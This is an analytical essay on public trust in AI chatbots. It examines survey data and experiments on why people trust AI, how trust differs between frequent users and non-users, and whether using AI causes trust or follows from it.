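More people trust AI chatbots than trust their representatives, and over a third think AI could make better decisions. One could argue from this that a large part of the public must want AI to govern, assuming people want whoever would decide best to be in charge.

People do not necessarily want the best decision-maker in charge. In the ninth round, 3.7% of participants wanted an AI to decide community matters, so they could make up at most a tenth of those who agreed that AI could make better decisions than representatives. The Collective Intelligence Project also asked participants to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans. On that assumption, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence. These people may think that lawmakers need the consent of those they govern, or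 that a convicted person is owed a human judge, however accurate the software.

People who agree that AI could make better decisions than their representatives may distrust politicians rather than want AI to govern. Suppose one person rates AI four out of ten as a decision-maker and representatives three, while another rates AI seven and representatives eight. Only the first would agree that AI could decide better, even though the second rates AI higher.

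Some evidence supports this reading. Representatives are near the bottom of the Global Dialogues ranking, and the Collective Intelligence Project takes this as a sign that people lack confidence in human institutions. The OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) reports that people are much less confident in governments' ability to balance competing interests fairly than in their administrative services. A statement about "better decisions" on people's behalf concerns the kind of judgement they doubt. More than four in ten people in the OECD survey thought AI could help governments improve services or cut costs, but fewer were confident that governments would put safeguards such as human oversight in place. They were judging AI as a tool of government, so their low opinion of government made them trust AI less.

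However, distrust of politicians cannot be the whole explanation. In the fourth round, 28% of participants trusted elected officials, while 72% distrusted them or were neutral. Only 38% of all participants agreed that AI could make better decisions. Even if all of them were among the 72%, nearly half of the people who did not trust their representatives still did not think that AI would do better.

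Participants were also more likely to choose AI over a person when the question did not mention politicians. The Collective Intelligence Project asked whether an AI system or a person would weigh participants' interests more fairly in a decision affecting daily life, CleanTechnica reports. Almost 40% chose AI and about 31% chose a person. This suggests that agreement about "better decisions" did not come only from dislike of politicians. Some participants may have pictured an official at a counter, but others may think AI is fairer than people in general. Hasan Aljabbouli, a computer scientist at New York University, suggested that the causes may include falling trust in governments and a perception that AI is more impartial than political or corporate actors.

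Comparing regions would not easily separate these causes. In the sixth round, the Collective Intelligence Project found higher trust in AI companies and lower confidence in government in Asia, and the reverse in Europe, so greater agreement in Asia would fit both explanations. A better test would randomly assign some participants to compare AI with their representatives and others to compare it with a judge, a doctor or a neighbour. If agreement fell sharply when the politician was replaced, most of the original agreement would reflect views of politicians.

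### Deferred trust

Two psychologists in Colombia, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), propose in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* that distrust of people in general leads to trust in AI. In what they call "deferred trust", a person who doubts the humans available turns to an AI system that seems more neutral or competent. They asked 55 psychology and nursing students (45 women, average age 19) to choose a guide for each of 30 situations, such as finding out when the light bulb was invented or wanting revenge on someone. The options were an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult and a priest.

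Students chose adults 35.05% of the time, AI 28.29% and peers 25.29%. AI's share depended heavily on the mix of situations. In nine of them, mostly factual, students chose AI 73.8% of the time. In the other 21, they must have chosen it only about 9% of the time. AI would have ranked first if the students had been asked more questions about inventions and fewer about revenge.

To test for deferred trust, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas trained a machine-learning model for each of three situations in which most students preferred AI. The models used students' backgrounds and their stated trust in each kind of guide to predict who would choose AI. The researchers then estimated how much each piece of information affected the predictions. In all three models, lower trust in priests, peers and adults shifted the predictions towards AI.

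The models predicted poorly, which limits what anyone can learn from them. The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen student who picked AI than to a randomly chosen student who did not. Guessing would give 0.5, and the three models' values were 0.61, 0.54 and 0.63. The study emphasises average precision, on which the models scored between 0.86 and 0.88. But average precision is high whenever most people give the answer being predicted, so a random ranking would score about 0.74 if about 74% of students chose AI. Always predicting AI would then be right about 74% of the time, more often than the models, which were right 61% to 71% of the time.

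A sample of 55 is too small for a question like this. In a typical situation that favoured AI, only about 14 students chose anything else, so each model had only those 14 to compare with the students who chose AI. A researcher would need about 190 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting even a simple correlation of 0.2 between distrust of people and choosing AI. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas call their study exploratory and say it needs larger samples from other cultures.

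The design has another problem, which a larger sample would not fix. Because participants had to choose one of five guides, anything that made the human guides less attractive made AI more likely to be chosen. A student who distrusted priests, peers and adults might choose AI without trusting it any more than other students did. The study can therefore show that people who distrust humans prefer AI to them, but not that distrusting humans led them to trust AI more.

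### Experiments that change only the label

Survey respondents may imagine that an AI system and a human would give different advice. Experiments can remove this difference by giving everyone the same advice and changing only its stated source. Older experiments of this kind produced two apparently opposite results, algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion. People show algorithm appreciation when they give a judgement more weight because it comes from an algorithm rather than a person, and algorithm aversion when they give it less.

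Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, had people make an estimate, showed them advice and let them revise. They measured the effect with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a participant guesses from a photograph that a stranger weighs 70 kg, receives advice of 90 kg, and settles on 79 kg. The weight of advice is (79 − 70) / (90 − 70), or 0.45. If another participant also starts at 70 kg but believes the advice came from other people, and moves only to 76 kg, the weight of advice is 6/20, or 0.30. A value of 0 means ignoring the advice, 0.5 means splitting the difference, and 1 means adopting it completely. The formula measures reliance rather than trust, and it fails when the advice equals the initial guess because the denominator is zero.

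Logg and colleagues found that lay people relied more on advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm rather than a person, whether they were judging someone's weight from a photograph, the popularity of songs or romantic attraction. This preference was weaker when participants chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, instead of another person's. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

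In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019), Castelo, Bos and Lehmann found that people trusted and used algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective than for tasks that seemed objective. Describing a task as more objective made people more willing to use an algorithm for it. Logg and colleagues' result for romantic attraction may fit this finding, despite seeming to conflict with it, because their participants were forecasting a number that could prove right or wrong. That may have made even attraction seem objective.

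Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, found that people objected to machines making morally significant decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, partly because they thought machines could not fully think or feel. They objected even when the decisions turned out well, so fear of a bad result was not the only reason. Limiting the machine to giving advice was one of several changes that showed some promise, but none easily removed the aversion.

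### Label and task effects with language models

These studies came before ChatGPT, and their participants had never held a conversation with a capable AI system. Experience with language models could have changed people's attitudes since then. Some people now ask chatbots about their relationships every week, and may no longer think that algorithms are useful only for numerical tasks.

Recent evidence does not show a general preference for advice labelled as AI. Li and Aral's search experiment found weak evidence that people trusted a text less when they believed AI had written it. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) found that some people were inclined to trust AI and others to trust humans, whatever the content or source of the information. Participants who preferred health professionals mentioned empathy, consciousness and accountability, while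 AI's clear presentation and objective tone increased trust in it. A doctor could copy that presentation and an AI system could imitate empathy, so a label alone cannot capture everything people compare when they choose between a doctor and AI.

Trust still depends strongly on the task. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adult citizens how much they trusted AI to do four things. The shares who answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount" were 47% for providing accurate information, 38% for creating original ideas, 32% for making unbiased decisions and 23% for making ethical decisions. Bigman and Gray's work would predict the low figure for ethics. The objective-subjective distinction explains the middle of the list less well, because more people trusted AI to create original ideas than to make unbiased decisions, even though original ideas seem more subjective. One possible reason is that a biased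 decision, which can lose somebody a job, does more harm than a bad idea.

Interviews from China suggest that people's reliance on AI depends on the stakes as well as the type of task. In *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026), one participant used AI drafts for relatively unimportant work but checked specialised answers against academic sources when accuracy mattered. Another trusted AI for practical help at work but distrusted it for news. The study concludes that stakes change how much trust a person needs before acting on an answer. If so, the participant who checked sources may trust AI equally in both cases but need more certainty when accuracy matters.

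### Enforcing moral rules and making moral decisions

Bigman and Gray's result does not show whether people object to AI in every moral matter or only when it has to decide what is right. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, separated deciding what is right from "moral compliance", which means upholding rules that somebody else has made. For example, a clothing company might adopt an outside standard against forced labour and appoint someone to check its suppliers against it.

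Their first four experiments put either an AI system or a human in that role and described the work identically. In the first, 259 people read about an athletic shoe maker whose ethics checks were done by either an AI system called Evalu8 or an executive. Their average intention to buy the shoes, on a seven-point scale, was 4.88 with the AI system and 4.53 with the executive. Among 396 Australian students, intention to buy was also higher with AI for milk (5.14 versus 4.64) and T-shirts (4.86 versus 4.48). The largest difference came in an experiment about a bank, where 299 people gave average ratings of 5.24 with AI and 4.21 with a human.

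Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this preference to suspicion of human motives, an idea close to deferred trust, and they tested it on far more people than the Colombian study did. Participants in the bank experiment saw stronger ulterior motives in the human (4.36 on a seven-point scale) than in the AI system (3.02). This difference statistically accounted for part of the gap in their ratings, but it is only a correlation. People who liked the AI system for another reason might also have assumed that its motives were good.

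The fourth experiment, with 601 people, therefore tried to change the motives directly by telling some participants that the agent, whether AI or human, had previously put financial gain before ethical guidelines. If AI's advantage came from suspicion of humans, it should have disappeared when both agents had the same bad record. Instead, buying intentions fell by about 1.35 points for both agents, and AI's lead was 0.30 points with the bad record and 0.32 without it. Nyilasy and colleagues point out that participants still saw worse motives in the human (5.34) than in the AI system (4.84) when both had the bad record. Because the perceived motives were never equal, the experiment is inconclusive about the cause of the preference.

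The fifth experiment compared the two moral roles, enforcing rules and making moral decisions. Half of the 302 US participants read about a clothing company that needed someone to apply existing labour standards, and half read about one that needed someone to decide what its standards should be. They then rated whether Evalu8 or a human called Everett would produce more ethical outcomes, on a slider from 0 (fully favouring the human) to 100 (fully favouring AI). The average was 46.9 for enforcing rules and 34.5 for making moral decisions.

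Participants found AI more acceptable as an enforcer than as a moral decision-maker, but they did not prefer it to the human in either role. The enforcer average of 46.9 is about one standard error below the midpoint of 50, so it is statistically indistinguishable from no preference. The moral decision-maker average of 34.5 is more than five standard errors below the midpoint, which indicates a clear preference for the human. Opinions varied widely, with standard deviations of 38 and 35 points on the 100-point scale.

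When participants explained their answers, 35% of the enforcement group mentioned AI's lack of ulterior motives, compared with 18% of the decision-making group. More people in the decision-making group said moral questions need a human (52%, compared with 33% of the enforcement group). This fits the low share of Americans who told YouGov they trusted AI to make ethical decisions.

People credit AI with impartiality, yet only 32% of Americans trust it to make unbiased decisions. The alternative they compare it with may explain this too. YouGov did not specify one, so respondents could measure AI against a perfectly fair judge. In the first four experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues, the alternative worked for a company that paid its executives according to profit. A person can think an AI system is biased and still prefer it to someone who might earn a bonus by ignoring forced labour. AI's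 advantage disappeared in the fifth experiment, where the alternative was Everett and the scenario no longer mentioned an executive. But Nyilasy and colleagues also changed the question and whether participants saw both candidates, among other things, so we cannot attribute the difference to the alternative alone.

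## How trust differs between frequent users and non-users

Frequent users of AI trust it far more than people who never use it. In NORC's November 2025 poll, 80% of Americans who used AI daily in their personal lives had some or a lot of trust in the information it provides, compared with 20% of those who never used it. This 60-percentage-point gap is much wider than the gaps between men and women (8 points), between graduates and people with a high school education or less (20), and between the highest and lowest income groups (23). The gap measured in other surveys depends partly on what the researchers counted as use.

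### How researchers measure prior use

The broadest measure of AI use is whether a person has ever used it. This groups someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 with someone who consults it all day. The results also depend heavily on the survey's wording and sample. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) lists three estimates for Romania. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 17.8% of people aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI in the previous three months. In an online panel, 62% used some form of AI at least every few months, and in a commercial survey, 83% used AI in at least one context.

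Surveys use frequency to separate light AI users from heavy ones, but they draw the line in different places. Enock and Margetts call people regular users if they use a chatbot at least weekly. *Artificial Intelligence* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) defines heavy users as those who used AI "many times" or "almost every day" in the past month. NORC asks about personal and workplace use separately and bases its trust figures on personal use, so someone who uses AI only at work counts as a "never user". This probably affects few people. In a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) found that only 3% used generative AI for work but not for personal tasks.

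Duration is how long someone has been using AI. Among Enock and Margetts's regular users, 55.5% had started more than a year earlier. A person can have had an account for years and rarely open it, so duration is a poor measure of how much experience they have. It is also hard to separate from frequency, because people tend to use chatbots more over time. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (*LLMs as Oracles*, 2026) analysed the chat histories of 52 people and found that the number of messages each person sent roughly doubled every year.

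None of these measures shows what people use AI for. Among regular users in Enock and Margetts's study, 64% used chatbots "very often" for practical tasks such as writing or factual searches, while 31% used them at least occasionally for personal and emotional support. A programmer who has AI write code every day may have no experience of its medical advice, but would still count as experienced in a survey that measures only frequency of use.

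Most surveys also depend on people's memory of their own use. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,237 people how often they used AI, then asked them the same question about four months later. The correlation between their two answers was 0.66. Across the two full samples, which largely overlapped, the share who used AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16%, and the share who had not used it in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. Some people may have cut back, but part of the change is probably error in how they remembered or counted their use.

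Researchers can avoid this problem by studying usage logs. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) linked users' survey answers to their accounts, because self-reports may reflect how people see themselves more than what they do. Cheng and colleagues asked participants to rank the ways they used AI, then analysed the participants' 140,834 messages. The participants had underestimated how often they asked AI for judgements or decisions on personal matters. But logs cover only the services a person shares, and few people take part. Of the 932 people who began Cheng and colleagues' screening survey, 139 qualified and 52 completed the study. The surveys of trust discussed below all rely on self-reports.

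Even an accurate log of chatbot use would miss AI that people encounter without asking for it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) surveyed a probability sample of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. It found that 49% use chatbots, while 60% read the AI summaries above search results and another 10% are not sure whether they do. Even if every chatbot user reads these summaries, at least 11% of adults read them without using a chatbot, which is more than a fifth of all non-users. In the same survey, 36% said they interact with AI of any kind several times a day or more, but only 16% use chatbots that often (Pew Research Center, *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily*, 2026). People counted as non-users may therefore be judging AI by text they have read, and not just by its reputation.

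### How large the difference is

NORC's figures show that trust rises with each step in frequency, but the steps are unequal.

| Personal use of AI | Share of US adults | Some or a lot of trust | No trust at all | Odds of trusting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 21% | 80% | 2% | 4.0 |
| Weekly | 16% | 73% | 1% | 2.7 |
| Occasional | 26% | 56% | 12% | 1.3 |
| Never | 38% | 20% | 43% | 0.25 |

Trust is 36 points higher among occasional users than among people who never use AI, 17 points higher among weekly users than occasional users, and 7 points higher among daily users than weekly users. The last difference could be due to chance, because the poll included only roughly 230 daily and 175 weekly users, which puts the margin of error on that difference at 8 points or more. Whether people use AI at all seems to matter more than whether they use it weekly or daily.

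Among daily users, 80% trust AI, compared with 20% of people who never use it. The share is four times as high, but the odds ratio is 16 because the odds of trusting AI are 4 among daily users and 0.25 among never users.

In Britain, Enock and Margetts found that regular use was by far the strongest predictor of trust in chatbots on all six topics they asked about. They report odds ratios, worded as "times more likely", which are harder to interpret than percentages. The estimates below convert each odds ratio into the percentages of regular users and other people who trust chatbots on that topic, using the overall level of trust and the share of the sample who were regular users (about 68%). They are approximate because they ignore the regressions' adjustments for age, gender, education and politics. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, the range of values that fit the data reasonably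 well.

| Topic | Odds ratio for regular use | Regular users who trust chatbots (estimate) | Everyone else (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal matters | 4.54 (3.10–6.71) | 80% | 46% |
| Climate change | 4.17 (2.84–6.16) | 80% | 49% |
| Health issues | 3.64 (2.51–5.34) | 76% | 47% |
| Personal relationships | 3.52 (2.35–5.36) | 46% | 20% |
| Public services | 3.39 (2.29–5.06) | 79% | 53% |
| Elections | 3.27 (2.26–4.76) | 72% | 44% |

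The survey provides no evidence that use matters more for legal questions than for elections, because the intervals overlap so much. On most topics, regular users are about 1.5 to 1.7 times as likely as other people to trust chatbots. The ratio is about 2.4 for personal relationships, even though the odds ratio is similar to those for other topics, because so few people in either group trust chatbots on relationships.

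The two surveys largely agree, although the British odds ratios are much smaller than the 16 from NORC's data. NORC's figure compares daily users with people who never use AI. Enock and Margetts compared weekly users with everyone else, about three-quarters of whom had used a chatbot at some point. If British people at each level of use trusted AI as much as Americans do in NORC's poll, grouping them as Enock and Margetts did would give an odds ratio of about 3.4, which is within the British range.

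Use is the strongest predictor of trust in chatbots, but it is an imprecise one. Enock and Margetts report a McFadden's pseudo R² of 0.07 to 0.10. This measure of fit would be 0 if use and the other characteristics did not help to predict who trusts chatbots, and would approach 1 if they predicted it perfectly. By the estimates above, about a fifth of regular users do not trust chatbots on legal matters, while almost half of other people do.

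Smaller studies of other populations also find that people who use AI more tend to trust it more. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, two-thirds of them in computer science. Students who used ChatGPT more than once a week gave it an average trust rating of 3.43 out of 5, compared with 2.85 for the rest. Their regression implies an odds ratio of about 3.1 for more frequent use, close to Enock and Margetts's results. Among the 934 people in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, those whose trust was one standard deviation above average used AI about 0.31 standard deviations more often than average. Trust was less strongly associated with the number of ways people used AI, at 0.18.

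Frequent users also rate AI higher relative to people and institutions. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports a Morning Consult poll from May 2026 in which 24% of US adults trusted AI more than Congress and 45% trusted Congress more. Among daily users, the two shares were nearly equal. The poll also found that 58% of the heaviest users had acted on AI's advice in the past week without checking it elsewhere, compared with about a quarter of all adults. This gap is weaker evidence about trust, because a third of Americans had never used a chatbot and so had no advice to act on. Daily users were also more likely to say they always check AI's answers (34%, against 15% of all adults), probably because people who have never used a chatbot have no answers to check.

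### How the share of users changes a poll's result

Because users and non-users differ so much, a poll's overall level of trust depends on how many users it includes. In NORC's data, about 68% of all users and 20% of non-users trust information from AI. If u is the share of users in a sample, the share who trust AI is:

68% × u + 20% × (1 − u)

The formula gives 50% when 62% of the sample are users, as in NORC's poll, and 65% when 93% are, as in Enock and Margetts's sample. The larger share of users accounts for the 15-point increase, with no change in anyone's opinion. Accounting for how often people in Enock and Margetts's sample use chatbots, as well as whether they do, raises the result to about 67%.

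This illustration does not correct the British results. It combines American levels of trust with the make-up of a British sample. NORC also asked about AI information in general, while Enock and Margetts asked about particular topics on a different scale. Their actual results were between 63% and 71% on five of the six topics, which is close to 65%, but that could be a coincidence.

People who volunteer for online studies often use AI more than the public does. About 68% of Enock and Margetts's sample used chatbots at least weekly, almost twice the 35% they cite from the Ipsos survey for the BBC. In a September 2026 follow-up for *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 32% of 500 participants in online research said they used ChatGPT at least daily. Pew's February figure for daily use of any chatbot was 24% of US adults. Growth in use between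 February and September may explain some of this difference, but the 32% counts only ChatGPT use, so the real difference could be larger.

A pollster could weight a sample to contain the right share of AI users, but there is no agreed figure for that share. Pew found that 49% of US adults use chatbots, and Rutgers found that 72% have used at least one major AI tool. By the formula above, estimated trust would be 44% with Pew's figure and 55% with the Rutgers figure.

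### What frequent users still worry about

Frequent users trust AI's answers more than other people do, but daily users in the Rutgers survey were almost as worried about AI as everyone else. Among daily users, 48% were worried, compared with half of all adults. Daily users made up 27% of the sample, so about 51% of the other respondents must have been worried.

Enock and Margetts did find that regular users were less likely to be worried about the potential risks of chatbots, with about a third of the odds of other people (an odds ratio of 0.35). Since about 70% of the whole sample were worried, that ratio corresponds to roughly 63% of regular users being worried, compared with 83% of everyone else. The two surveys also defined regular use differently. People who use AI several times a week are regular users in the British survey but belong to the comparison group in the Rutgers one.

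The Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys suggest that people who use AI more are much more likely to expect benefits from it over the next ten years, but almost as likely as other people to expect harm to jobs or privacy.

| Expected impact of AI | Did not use AI in past month | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive for medical research | 31% | 52% | 72% |
| Positive for education and skills | 14% | 23% | 44% |
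| Positive for the US overall | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| Negative for employment | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Negative for privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Among people with jobs, the same surveys show no clear link between AI use and fear of losing work or hours to AI. About 42% of heavy users, 39% of light users and 46% of non-users with jobs were worried, but that wave included fewer than 200 non-users, so these differences are too small to show a pattern. Among all respondents, heavy users were the most worried, at 31%, compared with 27% of light users and 26% of non-users. However, 43% of non-users were not working, compared with 26% of heavy users.

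NORC's results also show that at least 21% of weekly users trusted AI's information but expected AI to make American society worse over the next 20 years. This is the minimum because 47% expected AI to make society worse, while only 26% had little or no trust in its information. For daily users, the equivalent minimum is 11%.

Trust among frequent users is also mostly moderate. In NORC's poll, 5% of adults had "a lot" of trust in AI. Even if all of them used AI daily, they would make up only about a quarter of daily users, so most of the 80% of daily users who trust AI must have chosen "some trust".

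### Where the association weakens or disappears

Use has a weaker association with trust once researchers take people's other opinions of AI into account. Kelley and colleagues included use, familiarity, excitement, concern and perceived usefulness in one model of trust in generative AI's results. In that model, people who used AI only for personal tasks had 2.3 times the odds of high trust that non-users had. The odds ratio was 1.49 for people who used it both at work and at home, and 0.75 for those who used it only at work, a group of just 49 people. Neither was statistically significant. Opinions had much stronger associations with trust. People who thought AI very or extremely useful had 21 times the odds of high trust of those who thought it not useful. Use may still matter, because people may find AI useful only after they have tried it, in which case adjusting for usefulness would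 remove part of the effect of use.

Familiarity and understanding relate to trust differently than use does. Bouyzourn and Birch found no difference in trust between students who were more and less familiar with language models, but students who said they understood how the models work trusted ChatGPT less than the others did (3.06 against 3.35). In the Chinese study, by contrast, people who rated their own AI literacy higher were much more trusting. Kelley and colleagues found that people who were very familiar with generative AI were more likely both to trust its results and to believe that it often makes mistakes. Asking people how much they know about AI is therefore no substitute for asking how often they use it. Self-ratings may not even reflect what people know. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of AI, but they scored hardly better than the average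 adult when judging statements about it.

Components of trust can also relate to use differently, which an average across them would hide. In the Chinese study, overall trust rose with use, but one of the scale's three components fell with both frequency and breadth of use when all three were analyzed together.

Young adults use chatbots more than older adults and are more pessimistic about AI's effects on society, but this does not show that frequent users trust AI less. Gottfried and colleagues at Pew found that adults under 30 were the most likely to use chatbots (66%) and the most likely to expect AI to harm society (48%). Among people aged 65 and over, 23% used chatbots and 35% expected harm. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 47% of adults under 30 think AI does more harm than good, compared with 39% of all adults. These questions were about AI's effects on society.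 When NORC asked about information from AI, 55% of adults under 30 trusted it, slightly more than the national average. Pew and Gallup published their results by age and not by frequency of use, and YouGov did the same with its results on trust in December 2025. These results therefore cannot show whether the young people who use AI most are also the most pessimistic.

Lucau and colleagues' comparison of countries seems to show no link between AI use and trust, but this may be another effect of who was in the sample. Denmark had the EU's highest rate of generative AI use in 2025 (48.4%) and Romania the lowest (17.8%), yet Romanians trusted AI slightly more, at 4.1 on a seven-point scale against 3.8 for Danes. The figures for use came from Eurostat, while those for trust came from online panels in a global study by KPMG and Melbourne Business School. In those panels, 62% of Romanians and 57%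 of Danes used AI at least every few months, so the more trusting country also had more users. KPMG says that its online panels in emerging economies include too many young, urban and university-educated people. Lucau and colleagues also warn that differences between countries cannot show whether individuals who use AI more trust it more.

Changes in trust over time are harder to explain by AI use. Between November 2024 and August 2026, the share of Americans who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% to 72% in the Rutgers surveys. If the gap in trust between users and non-users had stayed as large as it is in NORC's data, this 22-point rise in use would have raised overall trust by about 10 points. Instead, confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed at about 46%. The gap may be smaller on that question than on the accuracy of information, but other polls found no general rise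 in trust either. In YouGov's survey, 21% of Americans said their trust in AI had increased over the past year and 25% said it had decreased. Either existing users became less trusting, or many new users came to trust AI less than earlier users did.

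## Why frequent users trust AI more

Using AI may build trust, because people get useful answers and come to expect them. But trust may also come first. People who already think AI is reliable take it up, sceptics stay away, and users who feel let down stop using it. Another factor, such as a well-paid office job or an optimistic temperament, may also make people more likely both to use AI and to trust it.

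All of these can be true at once, but they predict different things.

| Explanation | When a person starts using AI | When researchers assign people to use AI at random | When more of the population uses AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use builds trust | Their trust rises | They come to trust AI more than people who were not assigned | Overall trust rises |
| Trust leads to use | They already trusted AI more than other non-users did | No effect on trust | Overall trust need not change |
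| Something else drives both | Their trust changes only if the other factor does | No effect on trust | Depends on the other factor |

### What a single survey can show

NORC concluded from its November 2025 poll that "familiarity with AI appears to build confidence" and that trust and use reinforce each other. But NORC asked about trust only in that poll, so it did not track whether anyone's trust changed after they started using AI.

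The survey's figures could mean that using AI builds trust, but they fit equally well with trust leading people to use AI. About 68% of users trusted information from AI, compared with 20% of people who never used it, which looks like evidence for the first explanation. But the same answers imply that about 85% of people who trusted AI used it, compared with about 40% of those who did not trust it, which looks like evidence for the second.

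Users can trust AI more than non-users even if using it lowers trust, because people who are disappointed may stop. Someone who tries a chatbot, finds it unreliable and gives up may answer "never" when a pollster asks how often they use AI. That moves a doubter from the users to the non-users and widens the gap in trust between the two groups. NORC's data may reflect this. Among adults aged 30 to 44, who trusted AI least, personal use fell from 70% in August 2025 to 65% in November, though a drop of that size in one age group could easily be chance.

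Statistical adjustment also does not show whether use increases trust or trust increases use. *The AI Adaptation Gap in Higher Education* (2026) reports a survey of 1,254 students, faculty and administrative staff. One model predicted trust from how intensively people currently used AI, along with other characteristics, and the coefficient for use was 0.108. A second model predicted use from trust, and the coefficient for trust was 0.106. If the first coefficient were read as the effect of use on trust, the second would have to be read as an almost equal effect of trust on use. The study states that its coefficients are not directional causal effects.

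In the first model, people who had used AI for longer did not trust it significantly more than newer users who currently used it as intensively. This hints that trust does not build up steadily with experience. But people with longer experience also used AI more intensively, so the coefficient for intensity may include some of the effect of experience.

### Education, work and general outlook

Education could be a common cause of AI use and trust, because graduates report more of both. In NORC's poll, personal use was 50% among people with a high school education or less, 60% among those with some college and 78% among graduates. The shares who trusted AI were 41%, 48% and 61%, respectively.

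Education by itself would produce a gap in trust of about four points between users and non-users, compared with the actual gap of 48 points. This estimate assumes that the three education groups are the same size and that users and non-users within each group trust AI equally. About 51% of users and 47% of non-users would then trust AI, because more of the users would be graduates.

Age explains even less of the link between use and trust. Adults aged 30 to 44 were more likely than those over 60 to use AI (65% against 50%) but less likely to trust it (42% against 50%). The odds ratios from Enock and Margetts's British survey also stayed large after adjustment for age, gender, education and politics.

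The type of work people do may partly explain the trust gap. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 49% of white-collar workers used AI in their jobs, compared with 18% of blue-collar workers. White-collar workers were also more likely to think AI would do more good than harm in their daily lives (43% against 32%). But this 11-point difference in outlook is too small to explain much of the trust gap, for the same reason as with education.

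A common cause would therefore have to be more closely tied to trust, such as general confidence in institutions or technology. In *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI*, Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 8,806 people in six European countries three times. Their model separates lasting differences between people from changes in the same person over time. People whose political trust was consistently higher, especially their trust in the EU, had more positive attitudes towards AI.

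Such people might also be more willing to try a chatbot, but the finding does not show that, and attitudes towards AI include more than trust in its answers. The finding does not fit well with the "deferred trust" idea that people turn to AI because they distrust other people. If that were the main reason people trust AI, those with little confidence in politics should think better of AI, but in this survey they thought worse of it.

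### Use has risen faster than trust

If use alone determined trust, overall trust should have risen as more people started using AI. NORC's polls show how large the rise should have been. In April 2025, 14% of Americans used AI daily in their personal lives, 12% weekly, 23% occasionally and 51% never. Applying the trust rates from November gives:

14% × 80% + 12% × 73% + 23% × 56% + 51% × 20% ≈ 43%

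The same calculation with November's levels of use gives about 50%, so trust should have risen by about seven points in seven months. NORC can't check this because it has no trust figure for April, but two other survey teams asked about trust more than once.

The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 22% of Americans trusted information from AI most or almost all of the time in April 2025, and 21% did in March 2026. Over the same period, the share who had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%. Trust did not rise, but these polls are a weak test of whether using AI increases trust. In the first poll, 43% of people who used AI very often trusted it this much, compared with 23% of those who used it sometimes, 21% of those who used it rarely and 11% of those who never did. At those rates, if six in every hundred Americans went from never using AI to using it as much as a typical user, overall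 trust would rise by only about one point, while chance alone could move the difference between the two polls by almost four.

Even the fall in the number of people who have never used AI is uncertain, because the survey question changed. In 2025, interviewers asked how often respondents used AI and offered "never" as an answer. In 2026, they read out a list of activities, and respondents had to volunteer that they had never used AI for anything.

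The Rutgers surveys are a stronger test because use rose by 22 points. At the rates NORC found, that would be enough to raise trust by about ten points, but confidence in AI stayed flat. The weakness of the Rutgers surveys is that they asked about the public interest. A person who finds that a chatbot writes good emails learns something about its competence but very little about whether AI serves the public.

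These results are evidence against the idea that use raises trust and nothing else changes. Use may still raise trust, because a general loss of trust could have cancelled out its effect. Confidence in AI can move by more than ten points in under two years for reasons that have little to do with use, as the opposite shifts among Democrats and Republicans showed.

There are also signs that opinion of AI is worsening. Between Quinnipiac's two polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. The share expecting more good than harm fell only from 38% to 34%, so some of the increase came from people who previously had no opinion. *Policy—not PR—will determine Gen Z's trust in AI*, a Brookings Institution commentary by Stewart and Tanner (2026), describes the same combination of rising use and growing scepticism among Americans born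 between 1997 and 2012. Among those with jobs, 48% said that the risks of AI in the workforce outweigh the benefits, up from 37% a year earlier. Stewart and Tanner link this scepticism to a decade of falling confidence in technology companies, which began before language models were widely known.

Some of the loss may have been among experienced users. In 2026, Quinnipiac did not ask how often people used AI, but in both years it asked how much they felt they knew about it, which is a rough substitute. In April 2025, only 18% of those who said they knew a great deal never used AI, compared with 61% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Among the first group, the share who trusted AI's information most or almost all of the time fell from 39% to 25% by March 2026. Each poll included only about 190 such people, so the decline is barely larger than chance could produce. If the decline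 is real, it could hide an effect of growing use on trust.

If trust leads to use, on the other hand, overall trust can stay flat as use rises without anything else pushing it down. For example, ten people might have trust scores of 1 through 10 that never change. At first the five most trusting use AI, so users average 8 and non-users average 3. Then the people with scores of 5 and 4 start using it too, so users average 7 and non-users 2. Use has risen from 50% to 70%, much as it did in the Rutgers surveys. The gap between users and non-users is still five points, and the average for all ten is still 5.5.

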